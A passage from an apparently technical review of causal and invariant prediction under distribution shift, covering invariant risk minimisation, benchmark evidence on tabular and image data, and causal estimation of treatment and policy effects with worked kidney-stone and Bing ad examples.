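For example, suppose the label Y is 1 or −1, and two unstable features, A and B, have equal noise. In one environment, A averages 3Y and B averages Y. In the other, A averages Y and B averages 3Y. Each feature's relationship to Y changes between environments, but A + B averages 4Y in both and so appears invariant. In a new environment where A averages −3Y and B averages −Y, the sum would average −4Y, and a predictor relying on it would tend to predict the wrong label. For the seven Toronto hospitals, the guarantee would cover at most six unstable features, far fewer than one would expect in medical images.

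The non-linear result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data, and so has a tiny penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model on data far from the training environments. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, its error rate is at least 97.5% minus a small correction. They also showed that risk extrapolation and several other alternatives have the same problems. A wide enough range of training environments would prevent this failure, but ordinary training should then do just as well.

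### The gap between the ideal and the trained objective

The ideal form of invariant risk minimisation requires that no function of the features could improve the predictions in any environment. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the predictions by a number would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this difference matters in a version of the coloured digits with two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to 1 or −1.

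Shape matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, so a model that always outputs zero scores 0.5.

| | Training (80%) | Training (75%) | Test (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Rescaling check only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

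With only the rescaling check, the method does worse on the test environment than ordinary training. Its predictor outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate a label of 1, and 0.29 when shape indicates 1 but colour does not. In the test environment, the label is about as likely to be 1 as not in the first case, and almost certainly 1 in the second. Yet no single multiplier applied to the outputs would reduce the overall error. The predictor passes the rescaling check however strongly colour correlates with the label, so more training environments of this kind would not help.

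Kamath and colleagues also found that the method is very sensitive to sampling. In finite samples, even a truly invariant predictor appears to vary slightly between environments, so a strict penalty can reject it. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, reports that performance can also fall sharply when the spurious correlation is strong, which is when protection matters most.

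### When the unwanted influence is known

Sometimes the analyst already knows what a prediction should not depend on, and has recorded it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this variable Z. They define a predictor f as counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. For example, changing the genre of a film should not change a model's estimate of how much a reviewer liked it. Nobody observes the same review written about two genres, so one cannot check the definition directly. But it implies a statistical pattern that one can check, using data from a single environment, and the pattern depends on the direction of causation.

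If Y causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same Y. If the features cause Y, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a confounder links Y to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. If the link instead comes from how the records were selected, the predictions must again be independent of Z among cases with the same Y, provided the association is entirely spurious.

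Choosing the wrong condition can harm a model's predictions. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, and a hospital has two scanners but uses the portable one mostly for its sickest patients. The disease causes the image, so among patients with pneumonia, the model's scores should not depend on the scanner, and the same holds among patients without it. Requiring the scores to have the same distribution for both scanners across all patients would prevent them from reflecting the higher rate of pneumonia among patients on the portable scanner.

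Veitch and colleagues tested this by adding each condition as a penalty when training a language model. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to create a spurious signal about the score, then reversed the signal and measured the share of predictions that changed. The opinion causes the text in these reviews, and the penalty matching that causal structure reduced the share to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty got it no lower than 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy. On real reviews where the label affects the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the spurious association changed, though it made the model somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

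The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. The promise of stable performance also assumes that the causal relations and the overall frequency of Y stay the same. An analyst has to know the direction of causation in advance and cannot learn it from these data alone.

### Later repairs

Some successors aim to make training easier. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* replaces the nested optimisation with a game between environments and reports similar or better accuracy with much less variation between runs. Others extend the idea to new settings, such as data without labels in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025).

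Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, instead question the search for a single invariant rule. They consider shifts in a hidden confounder that affects both the inputs X and the target Y. In their example, Y rises with X within every environment, but environments with higher X have lower Y, so a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation made similar mistakes.

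The researchers address this by letting the relation differ between environments. When the model was given summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of X, it recovered the correct upward slope. This approach requires a batch of unlabelled records from a new environment before the model can make its first prediction there. Adding an input that carries information about the hidden confounder improved predictions further. In the hospital example, lactate could play this role if nobody recorded severity, although a predictor restricted to causes would leave it out. Reddy and colleagues argue that such confounding is common in real tabular data and helps explain why ordinary training on all available inputs often rivals methods designed for distribution shift.

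## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

So far, the evidence for causal and invariant predictors has come mainly from theorems, simulations and images of digits that researchers artificially coloured. On data collected for other purposes, ordinary training on all available inputs has usually done at least as well, even in new environments. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a weakness in the causal methods or in the datasets.

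### The image benchmarks

By 2020 there were many methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model in some environments to predict in others. Their inventors had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and ways of choosing settings, so the reported gains were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. With careful tuning, ordinary training equalled the best results on all seven.

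They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On the coloured digits, for example, invariant risk minimisation lost its advantage when its settings were chosen using only data from the training environments.

A later benchmark study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), attributes most of the gains reported before 2020 to inconsistent evaluation. It adds that methods that excel on synthetic tasks lose a lot of accuracy on WILDS, a suite of ten datasets from real applications such as satellite imaging.

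When an invariant method fails on an image benchmark, the reason is unclear. The network has to construct its own features from pixels, so it may never have learned the causal features, or it may have learned them and they did not help.

### Sixteen tasks with named features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables of personal information, in which every input has a name and one can look up what is known about its effects. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the inputs after consulting published research, government sources and an intensive-care doctor:

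- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- The arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

| Task | Environments differ by | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
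|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | US census division | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US census region | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

On each set of features, the researchers trained boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. For tasks with at least two large enough training environments, they added five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. They tried 50 settings for each method and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out in-domain data. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

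Within the margin of error, models using all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in and out of domain. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well on every task as those using only the strictly causal ones. On seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Nastl and Hardt found that predictors using all features often lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than those using only causal features. The causal predictors lost less only on hospital mortality, where their five inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The best of them predicted the more common outcome for every patient, so it could not tell one patient's risk from another's even though its accuracy held up well.

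The causal training methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in the data did not help either. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every set of inputs, returned causes for only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

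To check whether a few wrong labels had produced these results, the researchers removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features on most tasks. The only exception was the task of predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly, where models did better without the variable for the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That variable is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

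### The diabetes task

In the diabetes task, a model uses answers to an American health survey to predict whether someone has a diabetes diagnosis. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity, diet, exercise and alcohol are only arguably causal, because diabetes also affects them. For example, people often eat better after a diagnosis, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

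The causal list therefore differs from the set of causal parents, or direct causes, of diabetes. It omits obesity, a major risk factor, and includes education, which affects diabetes through factors such as diet and medical care. If those links differ between racial groups, the relation between education and diabetes will too. The invariance argument applies to the complete set of direct causes, so it gives no reason to expect stability here. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the strict list may omit some parents. They intended the broader list to include them, but it also includes features that are partly effects of diabetes.

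On all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy. This is surprising, because on their own the anti-causal features were useless in-domain and sometimes did extremely badly out of domain. For diabetes, a possible explanation is that the disease may damage the heart and arteries in much the same way in every racial group, which would make heart disease a stable effect that a predictor can safely use.

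The predictors differed little on this task. All of them had an out-of-domain accuracy of roughly 82% to 84%, including one that always answered "no", because most people do not have diabetes. Averaging the accuracy for people with diabetes and the accuracy for people without it gives 50% for always answering "no" and only about 55% for the best models.

Reddy and colleagues give average out-of-domain accuracies for tasks from the same collection:

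| | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures average over five random choices of settings, which may have hurt the last two methods most. For boosted trees, nearly all of the improvement comes from using the broader list of causes, and two of the methods do slightly better with that list than with all the features. The evidence against using a short list of undisputed causes is therefore strong, but the broad list and the full set perform almost equally well.

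### When the causes themselves shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks on which the causal features had done especially badly. Using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements, they found that many of the features with the largest concept shift were labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth on the income task. Many non-causal features hardly shifted, which helps explain why models did better with them.

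They illustrated the point with simulated data:

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, a and b are fixed, and s is 1 in training. The model that used all the features did better when s was 1 in the test data, and the model that used only x did better when s was −1.

Ignoring r improves predictions only if the relation between r and y loses more than half its strength. Suppose x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1, and bᵀr has variance B. With plenty of training data, the model with all the features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²B, and the model with x alone has an error of 1 + s²B. The second is smaller only if s is below ½. Strictly, the equation makes r a cause of y too, but one with an unstable effect, so the simulation demonstrates the danger of unstable inputs, whether or not they are causes.

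Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. A third possibility is that the relation between one cause and the target shifted while the mechanism stayed the same, as happened with the drug and death in the hospital example, where severity was the missing parent.

None of these explanations would have helped someone who needed a model. Nastl and Hardt chose causes from the literature, as a careful analyst would, and ended up with unstable features. Machlanski and colleagues object that they should have tested the features for stability first, but invariant causal prediction does that, and it found almost no stable features.

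### Hidden confounding shift

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments, which they call hidden confounding shift. Let U be a hidden variable that affects both the inputs X and the target Y. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U = u) P(U = u | X)

When the distribution of the unrecorded variable U changes, P(Y | X) will generally change too, even if P(Y | X, U) is the same everywhere. P(X), P(Y) and P(X | Y) can shift at the same time.

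The researchers looked for such shifts in eight of the benchmark datasets using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If X is the inputs, Y the target and E the environment, then I(X; E) measures covariate shift and I(Y; E) measures label shift. Concept shift is I(Y; E | X), the extra information that the environment gives about the target once the inputs are known. For the diabetes dataset, they report 0.022 for covariate shift, 0.048 for label shift, 0.032 for the shift in P(X | Y) and 2.132 for concept shift.

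The last figure cannot be right. A yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information, so nothing can supply 2.132 bits about it. Mutual information also obeys the identity

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

so the other three figures imply a concept shift of about 0.058. That is still above zero, and the other datasets also show every kind of shift. This fits the researchers' explanation but does not prove it, because a change in the mechanism itself could have the same effect. American states, for instance, have different rules on who can receive food stamps, the target in one of the tasks.

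The proposed remedy is to learn a separate relation for each environment. Suppose E is 1 or −1 and the hidden variable U equals E, with

X = U + N₁

Y = X − U + N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1. A model that knows the environment can predict X − E, for a mean squared error of 1. The best linear predictor from X alone is X/2, with an error of 1.5. The relation between X and Y has the same slope in both environments but a different intercept, and pooling the data blurs it.

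Reddy and colleagues also state a general theorem. Let φ(X) be the features that a model constructs and Ŷ its prediction. If U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, they say that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right measures the information the features carry about the target within an environment, and the second is the part of that information missing from the prediction. The equation would mean that the features are exactly as informative in the pooled data as within each environment. The example above contradicts this, since knowing E improves the prediction. The practical advice still holds, because environment-specific relations help in that example. In the researchers' experiments, the difference between the two terms tended to rise with accuracy, and boosted trees scored highest on both.

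They also explain that extra features are useful because these features can carry information about U. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers observe that boosted trees handle these shifts better than methods designed for them. Another approach trains one expert model for each value of the hidden confounder. Reddy and colleagues note that this approach assumes every value in the new environment also occurred in training.

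On this argument, the theory can still be correct, but the practical advice to use only causes no longer follows from it. If important confounders are usually missing from the data, Nastl and Hardt were right to recommend training on all available features.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models' out-of-domain accuracy against their in-domain accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Formally, there are constants a and ε such that every model f satisfies

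|Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

where ε is small and Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive a means that the models that do better at home also do better away. Many people have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them would gain accuracy in training environments and lose it elsewhere.

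Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude instead that most benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would expose the problem. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a benchmark is a useful test only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the small example with an unstable effect Z, the strength b had to fall from 1 to below about 0.38 before ignoring Z gave better predictions. A benchmark in which b fell only to 0.8 would favour ordinary training and would not show what happens when b is −1.

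Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model could score well by detecting the tube and then miss patients who had not yet received one. Testing it at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

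The researchers proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions for a good test hold. Most of the datasets they examined from the main benchmark suites still show it. They recommend prioritizing datasets without the pattern and not averaging results across both kinds.

That advice suits someone who wants to know whether a model relies on spurious correlations. It is a poor way to estimate how often such reliance causes harm, because it excludes the datasets on which ordinary training works. If most real shifts resemble the existing benchmarks, ordinary training remains the sensible default, and the chest tube is a case to test for separately.

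### Failures hidden in the average

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many cases on which the better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test cases each one got right. They searched for the subset of cases on which higher in-domain accuracy was most strongly associated with lower accuracy, and used separate groups of models to run the search and check its result. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower.

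| Dataset | Task | Out-of-domain cases | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormality or none | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon (one hospital) | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Terra Incognita | Animal in a camera-trap photo | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | Object in a sketch | 3,929 | 250 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the cases and −0.60 within a subset containing 77% of them. A search for a negative correlation is likely to find some cases that fit, so the result needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search was not just selecting difficult or mislabelled images. The effect was weaker but still present when the search used one family of network designs and the check used another.

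The subsets varied greatly in size, and the PACS one is too small to matter much. It is also hard to say what the cases have in common. The chest X-ray subset had a somewhat different mix of sexes, races and medical conditions, but the researchers note that models can use signals people cannot see.

This is good evidence that an average can hide harm to a large group. It does not show that a causal predictor would have done better for that group, because the study did not compare training methods on these subsets.

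### Where causal and invariant predictors have won

Causal predictors have the clearest advantage when a correlation reverses or vanishes, as in the coloured digits. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods also failed on a similar version of that task, and that adding another training environment with the usual correlation did not help. But adding one with the correlation reversed made the gap between the worst and the typical accuracy much smaller. For this kind of shift, more varied training data can provide much of the benefit of a special method.

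Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated the prediction of lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume did not cause cancer in the simulation, but it improved predictions on data like the training data. They then simulated a randomised trial that broke the correlations between lung volume and the treatment. Models with only smoking and diet as inputs did better in the trial. Pichler and Hartig had the advantage of knowing the causal graph because they had specified it themselves.

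There is less evidence from real data. Nastl and Hardt mention a study that trained models on American intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models that used the raw data became much less accurate. Models lost little accuracy if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. This arguably supports causal modelling if the groups correspond to causes. It also resembles the sepsis example, in which the remedy was to calibrate the monitors.

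### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models complicate these comparisons because it is often unclear which environments their training data included. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further on the benchmark data. On the subsets where the other models had shown an inverse relation, these models had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as robustness, because the training data might have included all of these public datasets or none of them, and in either case the benchmark's division into familiar and new environments would not apply.

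Causal analysis has had more success with a different problem, predicting when a language model will make a mistake. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located parts of a model's internal state that affect its answers. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two limits, and a distribution shift might replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers predicted whether an answer would be right by checking whether the model still computed the quantities it needed. Across five tasks, their best method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Because the causes they studied are inside the model, this result does not directly support choosing inputs that cause the target in the world.

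### How often the conditions hold

Nobody in this debate disputes the worst-case theorem. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict it, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in the kind of tables they studied. Machlanski and colleagues take the same results as a sign that the assumptions failed, and Reddy and colleagues name hidden confounders as the reason.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features might work. If environments differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best predictor in one is the best in all of them, and modern methods can often get close to it on tables with few features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the data also contain concept shifts. Nastl and Hardt add that many social scientists would not expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee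 much more than in California.

Researchers still disagree about how often real shifts are severe enough, and records complete enough, for causal predictors to do better. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues have identified a few datasets that they consider suitable for such a test, and recommend looking for more in events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

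## Choosing actions: estimating what a decision will cause

On real data, ordinary training on every available feature has usually predicted at least as well as causal methods. But a model that predicts accurately can still recommend the wrong action, because a decision replaces part of the process that produced the data.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the search engine Bing, which chooses the ads displayed prominently above its search results by multiplying each ad's estimated click rate by the advertiser's bid. The researchers considered adding the top ad's estimated click rate as an input to the model that estimates clicks on the second ad. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked the second ad 7.5% of the time when the top ad's estimate was high and 6.2% when it was low. But the difference reversed when pages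 were grouped by the second ad's own estimate. Where that estimate was low, the rates were 4.8% with a high top-ad estimate and 5.1% with a low one, and where it was high, they were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on every ad, while a strong top ad draws clicks away from the one below.

The new input would probably make the model's predictions more accurate. It would also lower the estimates for second ads on shopping searches, so Bing would move more of them to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. Bottou and colleagues expected the more accurate model to lose clicks and money, but warned that unknown confounders could reverse even this conclusion.

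### The kidney-stone data

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), by C. R. Charig and colleagues, compared ways of removing kidney stones. One was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which is keyhole surgery through a small cut in the skin. The doctors counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

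| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery did better overall, but open surgery did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors used open surgery mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder, as severity was in the earlier drug example.

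The adjustment formula from that example applies here, with stone size as Z. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. If all of them had had open surgery, the estimated success rate would be 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%. For keyhole surgery it would be 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%. These are almost exactly the unadjusted overall rates with the two treatments swapped.

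The reversal is weaker evidence for open surgery than it first appears. With groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval for open surgery's advantage in success rate runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points. A decision also depends on cost and risk. Open surgery cost the British health service about £3,500 per patient, compared with £1,861 for keyhole surgery, and it carries the risks of a major operation.

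In his web note *Confounding*, Léon Bottou explains that we trust the split table more than the overall one because we expect the outcome to depend on the patient's condition and the procedure in the same way, no matter how doctors choose the procedure. This is again the assumption of independent mechanisms.

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, set out the conditions under which adjustment gives the right answer:

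- Among patients with the same Z, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how each patient would fare under either treatment. This is called ignorability, and it fails if there is a hidden confounder.
- Patients with every value of Z must have some chance of getting each treatment, which is called overlap or positivity.
- One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and each treatment must be a single well-defined thing. The kidney data strain this condition, because "open surgery" covered several different operations.

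The treatment must also not change Z. For instance, adjusting for the length of a hospital stay could hide part of the harm that a major operation causes.

Ignorability is the most troublesome assumption because we cannot confirm it from the data. Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both the choice of operation and its success, and accounting for that availability might reverse the conclusion again. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments with the equivalent of a coin toss, which no confounder can influence.

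### Taking the result to another hospital

Suppose a second hospital treats harder cases, so that 80% of its patients have large stones. Using the success rates from the London study with the new hospital's mix gives 0.2 × 93.1% + 0.8 × 73.0% = 77.0% for open surgery and 0.2 × 86.7% + 0.8 × 68.8% = 72.3% for keyhole surgery. Applying a causal result to a different population in this way is called transport. Judea Pearl and his fellow computer scientist Elias Bareinboim developed its general theory, in which an analyst marks on the causal graph which mechanisms may differ between the populations and then works out which results still apply. In the simplest case, with T for the treatment and an asterisk for the new population, the formula is

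P*(success | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(success | do(T = t), Z = z) P*(Z = z)

The first factor comes from the old population and the second from the new one. The new hospital only needs to know how common large stones are among its patients, and the old one can send its success rates by stone size without sharing patient records.

The main condition is that patients with the same Z have the same distribution of outcomes under each treatment in both populations (de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans, 2024, *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*). Z therefore has to include everything, apart from the treatment, that affects the outcome and differs between the hospitals. "Large" may be too crude a category if the second hospital's large stones are much larger than London's. Its surgeons may also be better or worse. Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also occur in the old data, because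 missing cases can't be reweighted.

In this example, transport changes the expected success rates, but open surgery remains the better choice. Its advantage falls only from 5.4 to 4.7 percentage points because it is similar for small and large stones. If a treatment helped one group and harmed the other, a change in the mix of patients could reverse the recommendation.

Analysts can also weight the old patients so that they resemble the new ones, or combine weighting with a model of the outcome. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues object that researchers usually test such methods by reporting an average error, which does not by itself show whether a method has transferred successfully. They propose simulating two populations with a known effect in the second, then statistically testing whether a method trained on the first recovers that effect.

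### Judging a new policy from old decisions

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "open surgery for large stones and keyhole surgery for small ones". Trying out a new policy can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so it would be useful to judge it from records of past decisions. Let xᵢ be what the decision-maker knew about case i, tᵢ the action taken and yᵢ the outcome. Let p(t | x) be the probability that the old policy chose action t, and π(t | x) the probability under the new one. Inverse-probability weighting estimates the new policy's average outcome as

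V_IPW = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(tᵢ | xᵢ) / p(tᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ

For example, we can estimate how many of the 700 patients would be treated successfully if all of them had open surgery. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had open surgery, so each of those 87 counts as 4.10 patients. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had it, so each counts as 1.30. Open surgery succeeded for 81 of the 87 and 192 of the 263, so the estimated number of successes is 81 × 4.10 + 192 × 1.30, or about 583. This is 83.3% of the 700 patients, the same result that adjustment gave.

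Bottou and colleagues tested the idea at Bing on the minimum score that an ad needs to appear above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, on a sample of 22 million pages. By weighting these records, the researchers estimated how many ads and clicks and how much revenue other settings would have produced. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages on which Bing had lowered the minimum by about 18%. The researchers could therefore use one randomised experiment to estimate the effects of many policies that Bing had never run.

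Weighting requires the probabilities p. Bing knew them because it had chosen them, but a hospital would have to estimate how its doctors decide. The alternative is to fit a model μ̂(t, x) of the outcome and average its predictions under the new policy, which goes wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two:

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σ_t π(t | xᵢ) μ̂(t, xᵢ) + [π(tᵢ | xᵢ) / p̂(tᵢ | xᵢ)] (yᵢ − μ̂(tᵢ, xᵢ)) }

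The first part is the outcome model's prediction. The second corrects it using the model's errors on the recorded cases, weighted as before. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities p̂ are right, as Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*

In the kidney data, suppose the outcome model ignores stone size and predicts a 78% success rate for every open operation. It then underestimates the successes among small stones by about 13 and overestimates those among large stones by as many. With the correct weights, the correction is (4.10 × 13.14 − 1.30 × 13.14) / 700, or 5.3 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 83.3%. If instead the outcome model is right for each stone size but the treatment probabilities ignore size, the errors within each size cancel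 and the estimate is again 83.3%. If both ignore stone size, the estimate stays at the misleading 78%.

### When the old policy never tried the action

Suppose the surgeons had never used keyhole surgery on the largest tenth of stones. Then p is zero for those cases, and weighting cannot make up for the missing records. The doubly robust formula still gives an answer, but for these patients it relies entirely on the outcome model's prediction, because there are no recorded keyhole outcomes to correct it.

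Actions that the old policy chose very rarely cause a milder form of the same problem. If doctors used an operation on one such patient in 1,000, that patient gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the whole estimate. Bottou and colleagues discard records whose weights exceed a limit, which they set at about the fifth-largest weight in the data. They then allow for the discarded part with a range. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, and the remaining records represent a share W of the cases the new policy would produce, then

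V_clipped ≤ V ≤ V_clipped + M(1 − W)

Here V_clipped is the weighted average without the discarded records. If a tenth of patients had no chance of getting keyhole surgery, the range for giving it to everyone would be ten percentage points wide. More records from the same surgeons would not narrow it, but trying the operation on some of those patients would. In the Bing experiment, this part of the uncertainty grew sharply when the researchers asked about settings more extreme than any Bing had tried.

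### Bounds for hidden confounding

When a confounder may be missing, an analyst can still estimate how far it could change the answer. The most cautious approach assumes nothing about how doctors chose treatments. Open surgery might have failed for all 350 keyhole patients or succeeded for all of them, so its success rate for everyone lies between 273/700 (39%) and 623/700 (89%). For keyhole surgery, the range is 41% to 91%. The advantage of open surgery could therefore be anything from −52 to 48 percentage points. With a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can never show which treatment is better.

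Sensitivity analysis gets narrower bounds by limiting the strength of the hidden confounder. In one common version, hidden factors may raise or lower a patient's odds of open surgery by at most a factor of Γ from the average for patients with stones of the same size. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For each stone size, the failure rate keyhole patients would have had with open surgery is then within a factor of Γ of the rate among patients who had open surgery. The same limit applies to the failure rate open-surgery patients would have had with keyhole surgery, compared with the rate among patients who had keyhole surgery.

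Open surgery failed for 27% of large stones. With Γ = 1.2, its failure rate among the large-stone patients who got keyhole surgery would have been between 22.5% and 32.4%. Combining such limits for both operations and both stone sizes puts the advantage of open surgery between 2 and 9 percentage points. At Γ = 1.34 the lower limit reaches zero, even before allowing for sampling error. Stone size changed the odds of open surgery by a factor of more than three in each direction. A hidden factor with much less influence than stone size on the choice of operation, such as the surgeon's experience, could therefore account for the whole advantage.

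The data do not determine the right value of Γ, so the analyst has to choose it by judgement. An instrument can sometimes narrow the range without giving a single answer.

### When more information made the driver worse

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's decisions without estimating their outcomes. This resembles an ordinary prediction problem until the model starts to act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light does not start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered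 has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

The researchers found the same pattern in earlier results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
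| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

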